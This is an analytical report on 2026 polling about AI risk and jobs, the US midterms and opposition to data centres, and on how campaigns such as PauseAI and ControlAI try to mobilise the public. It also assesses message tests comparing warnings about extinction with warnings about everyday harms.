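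Comparing users with non-users gives some support to the idea that using AI reassures people. In an April 2026 Chapman University survey of 1,221 Americans, 46% of those who use AI at least weekly feared that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never use it, according to the Greek site Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. But the gap may exist because people who are afraid of AI avoid it. The idea also fits poorly with the trend among young adults, since most of them use chatbots and their concern has risen fastest.

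### Jobs

Fear for jobs is the explanation with the clearest support from repeated poll questions. If it is raising concern about AI, more people should expect job losses, with the steepest rise among those starting their careers, and the rise should begin before the incidents of July 2026. Answers to four questions from three pollsters all moved in the predicted direction.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
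|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years (McClain and Park) | 64% (2024) | 71% (2026) |
| AI will reduce US jobs over 10 years (Gallup) | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| AI will decrease job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete (Gallup) | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

The 14-point rise in the trend tables of Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) took less than a year, and the shares expecting more jobs and no difference both fell. In the polls that report results by age, young adults' views changed most. Among those under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in Pew's surveys and from 62% to 75% in Gallup (2026). The figure for workers, from *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), concerns technology in general.

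In a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026). Expecting job losses may make people more pessimistic about AI in general, or people who already dislike AI may be more willing to believe that it will destroy jobs.

Expecting job losses is also different from seeing them. By the end of October 2026, American employers had blamed AI for 121,401 job cuts that year, about one in five of those announced, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*. Yet total announced cuts were 44% lower than a year earlier. The blog's author suspects that employers blamed AI partly because it sounded best in a press release. If so, coverage may have raised concern after all, through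 business news about layoffs that didn't depend on any AI risk campaign.

People aged 50 to 64 don't fit the explanation. The share of them who expect fewer jobs rose slightly between 2024 and 2026, from 69% to 72%, while the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 56% to 47%. Perhaps they expect to retire before AI affects their own work. If so, a threat to their own jobs would raise their concern, but a general belief that AI will destroy jobs would not be enough. But Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026) found that 53% of Americans feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, with little difference between age groups. Some parents in their fifties may worry about a child's job while finding AI useful in their own.

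## From concern to political priority and action

The claim's last two premises are that concern becomes salient and that people then act on it. A month before the November 2026 US midterms, 62% of registered voters thought AI could put humanity's future at risk, but the share who treated AI as a priority ranged from 1% to 56% in polls taken that year. Much of that variation comes from how pollsters asked the question.

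### How pollsters measure salience

The strictest method is an open question, in which pollsters ask people to name the most important problem facing the country without offering a list. AI counts only if people think of it unprompted and rank it first. Dana, the nurse who worries about losing control of AI but names the cost of housing, adds nothing to AI's total. That would still be true if AI rose from tenth to second among her worries, so an open question can miss large changes in concern among people who rank another problem first.

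In a forced choice or ranking, people choose from or rank a list of issues. They don't have to think of AI themselves, but they still have to weigh it against other issues. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) covers 1,500 likely voters in contested congressional districts in May 2026, and appears to have used a list of this kind. About 1% chose AI, or some 15 people, while 15% chose government corruption. The results also depend on which issues the pollster includes. If a list offers only the economy, democracy, crime, foreign policy, health care and immigration, nobody can put AI first.

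People rating a list of issues can call any number of them important. Pew Research Center asked registered voters whether each of 16 issues was very important to their vote (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). AI ranked eleventh at 44%, just behind gun policy, while the economy ranked first at 84%. The 16 percentages add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight issues very important, and AI accounted for only about 5% of those answers. A voter who rates AI very important may therefore rate seven other issues the same way and care more about some of them.

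A single Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,765 adults, taken in the last days before the election, shows the same gap. According to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), 42% of registered voters said that limiting the construction of data centres was very important or the most important issue. But when pollsters asked for the top issue in deciding their vote, 48% named the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which leaves 13% for all other answers, including AI.

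Pollsters can also ask people what influenced their vote. This is the closest measure of mobilisation because it concerns something people did, but the answers are reliable only if people know why they voted as they did. Someone who has voted Democratic for thirty years may name an issue that makes this year's vote seem carefully reasoned, even if they would have voted the same way without it.

### The midterm elections

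In CNN's voter poll, which used that last method, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote, and another 33% called them a major factor. By comparison, 49% called the cost of living crucial.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, presumably the sum of CNN's two figures. According to the encyclopaedia article *2026 United States elections*, CNN, CBS, ABC, NBC, Fox News and the Associated Press shared a single survey, conducted by the research firm SSRS, so the CBS figure does not independently confirm CNN's. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) lists up to 79,668 respondents for some questions and about half as many for others, so sampling error can hardly explain the results.

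Nearly a quarter of the electorate is a large share for an issue that almost nobody chose in the May survey, but "crucial" is also a rating that voters could give to several issues. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory*, a CNN analysis of the final data, reports that among people who voted for a Democratic House candidate, 62% called government corruption crucial and 59% called the cost of living crucial, so at least 21% must have chosen both. Fewer than 30% called AI data centres crucial, and the survey's separate question about the nation's single top issue did not offer AI as an option.

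It is harder to say whether the issue changed anyone's vote. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still predominantly voted for Republican candidates. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, reports that in August 48% of people who opposed data centres intended to vote for the local Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to supporting the Democrat after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. They suggest that the industry's unpopularity hurt Republicans, which is plausible because President Trump strongly supported building data centres. But some voters may have chosen the Democrat first and then picked up their opposition to data centres from the campaign, and one survey can't show which explanation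 is right.

Many voters also favored neither party on AI. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Even among Democratic House voters, roughly half thought neither party could handle the issue better. Someone who is very worried about AI but trusts neither party with it has no obvious way to express that worry in a two-party election, so their vote may understate how much AI matters to them.

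### What opposition to data centres says about AI risk

CBS News and Scripps News both describe the item in the voter poll as "AI data centers". A voter's answer would look the same in the results whether she calls the item crucial because she fears superintelligence or because a proposed site would use too much water.

Opposition to data centres is very broad and has grown quickly. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre in their area, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll that puts the figure at 72%. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that the share of voters opposed rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026. Support fell by only 6 points, so most of the net rise came from the quarter of voters who had previously taken neither side. An Annenberg poll cited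 in PBS News' *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms* found that opposition rose from 49% to 61% between early 2026 and that summer.

General concern about AI hardly changed in the Pew and Quinnipiac polls over roughly the same period, which suggests that most of the new opponents were reacting to the buildings themselves.

In the August survey, 28% of respondents cited damage to the environment as a reason for opposing data centres, 15% cited their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. If voters who called data centres crucial had similar reasons, 13% of them would be motivated by distrust of AI, or perhaps 20% if the researchers calculated the share from all adults rather than only opponents. That would be 3% to 5% of the electorate. This estimate is rough because people who feel strongly may have different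 reasons from everyone else, and distrust of AI covers much more than fear of losing control of it.

Some people oppose data centres but want AI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes CNBC figures showing that nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement want companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulation, while 27% favour a pause. Yet more MAGA supporters oppose a data centre within 10 miles of home (40%) than support one (29%). Among Democratic House voters, 88% oppose a local data centre and 65% think AI will mostly hurt society, so at least 23% oppose a local data centre but don't think AI will mostly hurt society.

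The two attitudes are still connected. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose data centres in their community, while those who expect it to help are more open to them. A data centre may give people with a vague unease about AI something specific to object to. Campaigners can also get a council or a ballot to stop a data centre, which they can't do with superintelligence. But a campaign that warned of extinction couldn't take credit for the 23%, and would have trouble taking credit for even the 3% to 5%.

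### What worried people do

Protests against AI have grown from a very small base. In London, turnout rose from a few dozen in the summer of 2025 to about 300 in February 2026. In November, Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported that hundreds walked from the BBC's building to Downing Street. Yeni Şafak also reported hundreds. Without a more exact count, it is unclear whether the November march was bigger than February's, but it was presumably not ten times as big, or the reports would have said thousands.

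American turnout was similar. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covers the San Francisco part of a nationwide protest in October. On 14 November, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to demand a treaty between the United States and China, according to an Agence France-Presse report on the Greek site Zougla. Michaël Trazzi, the video-maker who disputed the rating of his TikTok clips, organised the protest. His movement, Stop the AI Race, had announced rallies in about 20 cities. If every city had matched San Francisco, the total would have been about 3,000 people. These protests followed a summer of hacking incidents and a month of extinction warnings from industry insiders, so organisers had probably never had a better moment.

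Membership figures are modest too. In mid-2026 PauseAI, not including its American counterpart, had more than 15 national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Its French chapter, the first to support itself, had more than a hundred paying members. The federation had spent less than $600,000 since 2023. That total is a poor measure of how many people give, because one grant can outweigh thousands of small donations. But it shows that public fear had not brought this organisation much money.

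More people write to lawmakers, and about 30,000 had used ControlAI's tools to do so by January 2026. Its mailing list has over 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails. Even if nobody wrote twice, that is roughly one British subscriber in five, among people who signed up because the subject interested them.

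Few people protest or write letters about anything, so these totals should be compared with those for other causes. The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign for a British climate law, got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs after its launch in 2005. Pro-Palestinian marches in London have drawn more than 300,000. Both causes had years of organising behind them, which AI campaigners have not had. But given these numbers, ordinary apathy is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the 62% of voters who agreed with the pollster's statement and the few hundred people who marched. Many of the 62% probably don't feel strongly about it.

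Research on the civil rights movement suggests another explanation. In 1964 the Freedom Summer project recruited volunteers for the dangerous work of registering Black voters in Mississippi. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared applicants who went with those who withdrew. All of them believed in the cause, and the two groups differed little in how strongly they believed in it. Those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organised before. If the same holds for AI, videos that make worried people more worried would produce few extra protesters unless someone those people trust also invites them.

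### PauseAI's argument for a constituency

PauseAI's leaders use this research to argue for using organisers rather than broadcasts. Their case starts with a member of the European Parliament who hears a good briefing on catastrophic risk, believes most of it and does nothing. Acting would use up political capital and put her in conflict with an industry that her government wants to attract. None of her constituents has written to her about it, so she turns to subjects they do write about. A better briefing wouldn't help, because she already agrees. A body of voters would help if she could see and count them, and if they would remember at the next election what she did.

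PauseAI says that at a conference it held at the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. This is only one example, and a politician who says this may be describing a real constraint or politely declining.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) provides better evidence. In April, senior congressional staff named the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living got 93%, and AI and data centres together got 6%. Staff saw hardly any constituency for AI policy, which roughly matched Navigator's 1% a month later. By November, they had more reason to expect trouble over AI, though mainly over where companies put their data centres.

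The argument also explains why general concern is not enough. PauseAI draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who thought that politicians respond to movements that show worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A poll can show numbers, but its respondents haven't committed to anything or agreed on a demand. A thousand letters asking for the same measure show unity, and even clumsy letters show commitment because each writer spent time on one. PauseAI therefore built an online tool that lets supporters send a personalised email in under a minute, although such an email shows less commitment than a message that takes an hour.

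Some objections come from inside the movement. Ruthenis considered the protests premature. Others doubt that public opinion has much influence on a decision like this, or fear that a mass movement would drift into general hostility to technology or attract violent people. PauseAI takes the last two risks seriously, so it requires its chapters to sign a charter and can withdraw their right to use its name. That gives it some control over its chapters, but it can't control angry people who never joined.

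PauseAI also concedes that an international moratorium on human cloning happened without a strong constituency behind it, but its leaders argue that the commercial and military incentives to continue are far stronger for AI. They are probably right, but the precedent shows that governments sometimes restrict a technology before the public demands it.

Critics have also questioned PauseAI itself. One reader of its appeal for funds argued that donors couldn't evaluate the group without a fuller account of its history with PauseAI US, and found its first replies evasive. Another asked whether volunteers knew that the money would run out in October 2026. The leaders asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to carry out their plans and $3.5 million to expand on every front. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive, was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would build a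 large and effective movement in under two years. Growth is plausible given the group's record, but the evidence so far supports an estimate of hundreds of marchers, and PauseAI had no participation figures before its first campaign with the email tool.

### ControlAI's route through Parliament

ControlAI's British campaign mostly targets Parliament rather than the public. Its staff write to parliamentarians they don't know, brief them in person about extinction risk, and ask them to sign a statement. The statement says superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

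In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author report that 125 parliamentarians had signed in support of the campaign by 5 May 2026, sixteen months after it began with no contacts. About three full-time staff held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians they met who didn't already support the campaign signed afterward. The 10,000 emails from British subscribers led to an estimated 5 to 10 signatures, or 4% to 8% of the total. On those figures, each signature took at least 1,000 emails, compared with about two meetings.

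That is strong evidence that a politician doesn't need public pressure to sign a statement, and it counts against the simplest version of PauseAI's argument. The imaginary member of the European Parliament might well have signed too, but the evidence doesn't show that she would defy her party or vote for a costly bill without that pressure.

The assessment also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. The evaluation isn't independent, because its co-authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. ControlAI also had a chance to comment on the draft. The co-authors disclose all this and invite criticism.

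The campaigns' ranking depends on which legislators they count. ControlAI's 125 signatories include 32 members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs. Several of the other campaigns mainly or only sought MPs, so the table compares MPs alone, with yearly rates calculated from the published totals.

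| Campaign | Goal | MPs | Duration | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding AI regulation | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | Climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

By this measure, ControlAI is level with Zero Hour and well behind The Big Ask and the People's Pledge. The comparison is unfair to ControlAI in some ways. MPs supported The Big Ask by signing a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little, and the campaign had well over a hundred staff. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, and 61% of respondents to a YouGov poll already wanted a referendum. ControlAI was asking about a danger that few MPs had considered. Zero Hour matched ControlAI's yearly rate with only one or two parliamentary staff,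 but it also had 75,000 registered supporters and an issue that Parliament had long accepted. The evidence supports the claim that cold outreach works surprisingly well on an obscure subject, but not that it is faster than public pressure.

### Results in law and policy

By May 2026, ControlAI's campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to the government's cyber security bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted the amendment with its input, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered it. Backbenchers can propose such an amendment, but a government with a majority can usually defeat it. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its supporters and about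 one with ControlAI, according to a count by lgonza and a co-author.

PauseAI's results are further from legislation. After the group's European conference, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the parliament, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development. In Britain, 60 policymakers signed a PauseAI letter criticising Google DeepMind over its safety commitments. A couple of months later, Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to its next major model, though it may have intended to do so anyway.

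The older campaigns are some evidence that laws need public pressure. The Climate Change Act passed in 2008, three years after the Big Ask began its mass letter-writing, and the People's Pledge contributed to the eventual referendum. But both campaigns asked for something many people already wanted. They were also chosen for comparison because they were well known and fairly successful, so they can't show how often public pressure fails. Greenpeace's more recent Project Climate Vote collected 223,737 pledges from voters but led to only 10,315 emails to candidates.

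In the United States, public opposition to data centres has produced laws within a year. Voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures to limit them in November 2026, according to Talking Points Memo, including a ban on construction in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. These measures restrict what companies can build in a state, but don't require them to show that they can control their models. Companies can also still train their models elsewhere.

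## Whether extinction or everyday harms move people more

In November 2026, American voters approved nearly every ballot measure to limit data centres, while protests against superintelligence drew a few hundred people at most. A year earlier, Trippenbach and colleagues argued that people act on harms they can picture in their own lives, and that warnings of extinction attract headlines but mobilise no one. They advised campaigners who fear extinction to talk about jobs and children instead.

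### The argument and who makes it

The argument has five steps:

1. People avoid reminders of their own death, so they notice an extinction warning and then dismiss it.
2. People underestimate exponential growth, so they don't believe AI could become dangerous soon.
3. People engage with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.
4. Extinction warnings therefore fail to mobilise the public, while warnings about jobs and children can succeed.
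5. Public pressure over everyday harms can produce laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause extinction, so without the fifth step their advice would do little about the danger they take most seriously.

Two of the preprint's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The paper recommends more message testing. Organisations that research audiences and design campaigns have a stake in finding that the choice of message matters, while groups that have built their campaigns on extinction have a stake in finding that it doesn't.

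### Death, exponential growth and personal relevance

The first premise comes from terror management theory, which holds that awareness of death causes deep anxiety and that people defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. The studies that Trippenbach and colleagues cite are about subjects other than AI, such as conversations about dying of cancer and the effect of reminders of death on opinions of brands. The theory is also in some doubt. In a project called Many Labs 4, psychologists at multiple universities repeated one of its classic experiments and did not find the expected effect, though some defenders of the theory dispute the analysis.

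Experiments on AI warnings also don't fit well with the premise that people push frightening thoughts away. In Johanna's experiment, the frightening article raised ratings of existential risk more than the hopeful one did. At the Harvard lecture, people who raised their estimate of the risk also tended to become more confident in that estimate (a correlation of 0.29, Kestin and Soares), which we would not expect if they were pushing the thought away. But that audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

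The paper also contains two counterexamples. It reports great public interest in news about people who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, even though those stories remind people of death too. It credits *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with mobilising the public, and explains that Hiroshima and the Second World War had made such destruction part of people's experience. If that explanation is right, public concern depends on whether a danger feels familiar, and the fear of death explains very little.

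The second premise has stronger research behind it. If an AI ability doubles every six months, it will be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as great after five years, but someone who adds the first six months' gain ten times will expect it to be only 11 times as great. Psychologists have found this error since the 1970s, even among highly educated people who know about it. But the error should also weaken warnings about jobs, because people who expect AI to improve slowly should expect it to replace fewer workers. It therefore can't easily explain why warnings about jobs ranked first in the message test and those about extinction ranked last.

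The third premise relies on the self-reference effect: people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. But remembering a message doesn't mean someone will write to a politician about it. Research on climate change offers closer support, since people who see climate change as a distant problem tend to be less concerned and less willing to act. However, the premise doesn't fit the "World Guardians", one of the two groups that Trippenbach and colleagues consider easiest to mobilise. People in this group vote and sign petitions at high rates and worry about future generations, but feel that their own jobs are fairly safe.

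The availability heuristic, a related idea in the paper, may explain more. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. A poll by Jain fits this idea. Software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries already most exposed to AI, were the only ones where voters did not oppose a ban on automation. Most voters work in neither industry, but they have probably heard of people in them who lost work.

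### Searches for extinction, suicide and regulation

Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends to compare worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, but remained very low overall. An international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November made little difference. Searches for "AI suicide" rose after news of deaths in Belgium, Florida and California. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the California death, that of a 16-year-old, was in the news.

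The comparison suggests that the 2023 statements did not start a lasting rise in curiosity, but "near zero" understates how much people searched. Rather than showing the number of searches, Google Trends sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and scales everything else to match, so one very high peak makes every other line look flat. If the peak stood for 100,000 searches a week, 400 weekly searches for "AI regulation" would appear as less than 1.

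Someone alarmed by the extinction statement might also have searched for Geoffrey Hinton or "superintelligence", and neither search would be counted. The timing doesn't prove that the deaths made people want regulation either, since the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models had taken effect on 2 August 2025 and could also have prompted searches. The paper also attributes a small August peak in searches for "AI extinction" to the suicide news, but it dates the peak to the middle of the month and the news to the end. If both dates are right, the news can't have caused the peak.

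### Worry about jobs, relationships and loss of control

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low among public problems, behind war, climate change and unemployment. When asked about particular harms, 60% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

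Concern about losing control of AI was about as common. Trippenbach and colleagues report a figure of roughly 60% from various polls, including this one. If everyday harms mobilise people better, it must be because worry about them leads to action more easily.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who agrees with the paper, reports that the Seismic Foundation found concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, wrote that this concern was "holding steady". The most likely explanation is that the two figures come from different questions. Campaigners can cite the fall as a trend only if both surveys used the same wording.

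### How best-worst scaling works

The paper's most direct evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

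They used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random. With invented messages, a question might look like this:

*Which of these would make you most likely to take action on AI, and which least likely?*

- AI could do your job for a fraction of your wage.
- A chatbot could become your child's closest friend.
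- AI could help terrorists build a biological weapon.
- AI could escape human control and end humanity.

Suppose Dana, the nurse, chooses the second message as most likely and the fourth as least likely. Her two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons between pairs of messages. Only the order of jobs and weapons remains unknown. A simple score for each message is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most} - \text{times chosen as least}}{\text{times shown}}$$

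In this test, each message would have appeared about 3,500 times. If people chose a message as most likely 1,100 times and as least likely 700 times, its score would be about 0.11. The method works well for ranking messages because it prevents people from rating everything highly, which they can do when pollsters ask which issues are important to their vote.

Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest overall. The results section shows existential risk last or second to last for most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract's claim that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is therefore too strong.

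These scores measure relative preference. Dana would give the same answers whether all four messages would make her write to her senator or none would. Every question also forces people to rank one message last, so some theme has to score lowest even if all six would work. The test therefore can't show how many people would act on any of the messages.

An average score can also hide a committed minority. Suppose that 8% of people always choose the extinction message as most likely, while the other 92% choose it as least likely half the time. Its score would be

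$$0.08 - 0.92 \times 0.5 = -0.38$$

which would probably put it at the bottom. Yet 8% of American adults is about 21 million people, far more than any protest movement needs. A campaign that wants voters in general to care should pay attention to the average. A group that recruits marchers should look for the people with the strongest reaction, even if the message bores or annoys everyone else.

With only three messages per theme, it is also hard to separate the effect of the theme from that of the wording. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the theme matters more. But a single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the average for mental health, and without it the theme would have scored about zero. The results for inequality look similarly fragile. People often chose those messages as the least persuasive. Yet the Institute for Family Studies' *The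 Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports an American test of public figures' statements in which one of the two with the highest net agreement said that AI works against the working man and helps to install "a rich and powerful elite". Agreeing with a statement is easier than acting on it, but better-written messages about inequality or extinction might have done better in October 2025.

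Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, especially among the oldest respondents and Trump voters, even though both involve mass death. People may find it easier to imagine a terrorist using AI than an AI acting alone. A later Quinnipiac University poll found that more Americans worried about people using AI to cause harm than about AI agents causing harm. Campaigners who want to talk about catastrophe could therefore start with human misuse.

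### A British trial in which jobs did badly

Social Change Lab, the protest research group, ran a more demanding test in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms, then measured how willing they were to act. According to the group's own summary in ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, AI's effects on the environment did best of 11 arguments, jobs did much worse, and extinction came last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the scores on an index of willingness to act: 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction.

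This is better evidence than the American test, because the researchers randomly assigned what people read and registered their plans in advance. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. But that share covers readers of all the arguments, so it doesn't show that the environmental argument produced more signatures than the extinction argument. If the researchers divided people equally, about 315 read each argument. With a quarter signing on average, a difference between two arguments would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

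As with a best-worst score, an index score of 14 out of 100 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. In its Manifund funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab also noted that messages that work in controlled settings might fail to mobilise people outside them.

Extinction was the weakest theme in both tests, which used different methods in two countries. Messages about jobs did best in the United States but only moderately well in Britain, and the American test had no messages about the environment. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt that fear for jobs will mobilise people by itself. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work. Yet they began from the observation that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies.

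*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the British result with what people do. It contrasts the 300 or so people on PauseAI's London march with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. It also counts over 800 community groups in 49 states organising against such projects. Comparing the march with the petition is unfair, because signing takes much less time than marching. A closer comparison is the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence, which has well over 100,000 signatures, though from a much larger population than one town. Extinction still looks weaker as a local cause, but by less than the essay suggests. Opponents of a data centre can also appeal to a council with the power to refuse permission, and people who fear superintelligence would not gain that advantage by changing their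 message.

### The case for talking about extinction directly

ControlAI (2026) tells people about extinction "without mincing words", partly to create common knowledge. A belief is common knowledge when people hold it, know that others hold it, and know that others know this too. A hospital worker may be worried about losing control of AI but keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues would find it absurd. If several of them privately feel the same and also keep quiet, they won't find out that they agree. A public warning could get them talking if they all know the others have heard it, even if it doesn't make any of them more worried.

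This argument fits the polls. About six in ten American voters already think that AI could put humanity's future at risk, so campaigns might achieve more by showing people that others are worried than by trying to create new worry. A message test in which people sit alone at a screen and choose the warning they prefer can't detect this effect. The argument is therefore plausible but untested. Pollsters could look for the effect by asking people how worried they think *others* are, before and after a campaign.

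Campaigns may also need to be direct about extinction risk because a country that stops companies from building superintelligence gives up profits and perhaps military power. ControlAI thinks governments will accept these losses, and keep accepting them as economic and political conditions change, only if they understand the danger. A government that acted out of concern about chatbots' effects on children would have no reason to accept them.

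By its own count, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. In Canada and Germany, where it had one employee each, it had raised the number briefed from about 50 to over 100 in two months. These briefings and its record of signatures in Britain are good evidence that politicians will listen to a direct warning. But politicians can ask questions for half an hour in a private meeting, which voters who see an advertisement can't do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* praises the briefings but argues that warning of extinction is the wrong way to build public pressure.

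Talk of extinction also repels some people who dislike AI. One commenter on that essay considered the risk "massively overblown" and would not join a movement solely about extinction, but would join one about already visible harms. The commenter also feared that a movement about extinction would help AI companies market their products. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* similarly accuses executives of using talk of extinction to shift attention from current harm. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that the warnings distract individual readers. But a campaign can lose allies over the accusation even if it is wrong, because people who believe it will suspect the campaign's motives.

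### What worry about everyday harms would lead to

The fifth step of the argument is the hardest to defend. Retraining might satisfy a worker who fears for her job, and an age limit on chatbots might satisfy a parent. Neighbours of a proposed data centre might be satisfied if it were built in the next county. None of these measures would stop a company from training a model it can't control. A long halt to AI development could also cause a recession and job losses, so a movement built around employment might oppose the halt that PauseAI wants.

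Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that pressure over everyday harms could end with measures such as parental controls, which calm the public without giving governments any new capacity. They argue that campaigners should use each scandal to demand broader rules, including safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator that can test a chatbot for harm to teenagers would be better able to test one for dangerous capabilities.

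In the first round of focus groups run by Engagious, in July 2026, participants backed all six proposed policies, including government testing and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Voters may therefore accept measures against catastrophe for other reasons, though liking a policy in a focus group is much easier than defending it against a determined lobby.

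*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British precedent. After the death of the teenager Molly Russell, public anger about harmful Instagram posts helped produce the Online Safety Act, which gave platforms broad duties and a regulator that could keep adding to them. The essay acknowledges that it is unproven whether rules prompted by narrow AI harms would expand in the same way to cover the most capable models.

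Recent American laws suggest that child safety and catastrophic risk may stay separate issues. In 2025 California passed one law on companion chatbots and another, SB 53, that requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Lawmakers wrote SB 53 to address catastrophe directly, so it isn't an example of concern for children spreading to other dangers. The G7 governments put child safety first and left loss of control out of their declaration, which also suggests that concern for children may not spread.

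### After the warnings of September 2026

Both message tests took place before September 2026, when warnings from inside the AI companies became front-page news. The paper's ranking of messages is still the best available guide to the general public, but its claim that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk is out of date, at least for American liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals are between a quarter and a third of adults, their rise would add only 5 or 6 points to the national figure, which may be why national polls moved so little.

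A Politico poll of 2,064 Americans from 13 to 15 September found widespread belief across parties that AI could destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. While 31% wanted AI development to continue, 48% wanted to pause it. But CBS News found in the same week that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Support for a pause may be weak, or may depend on China pausing too.

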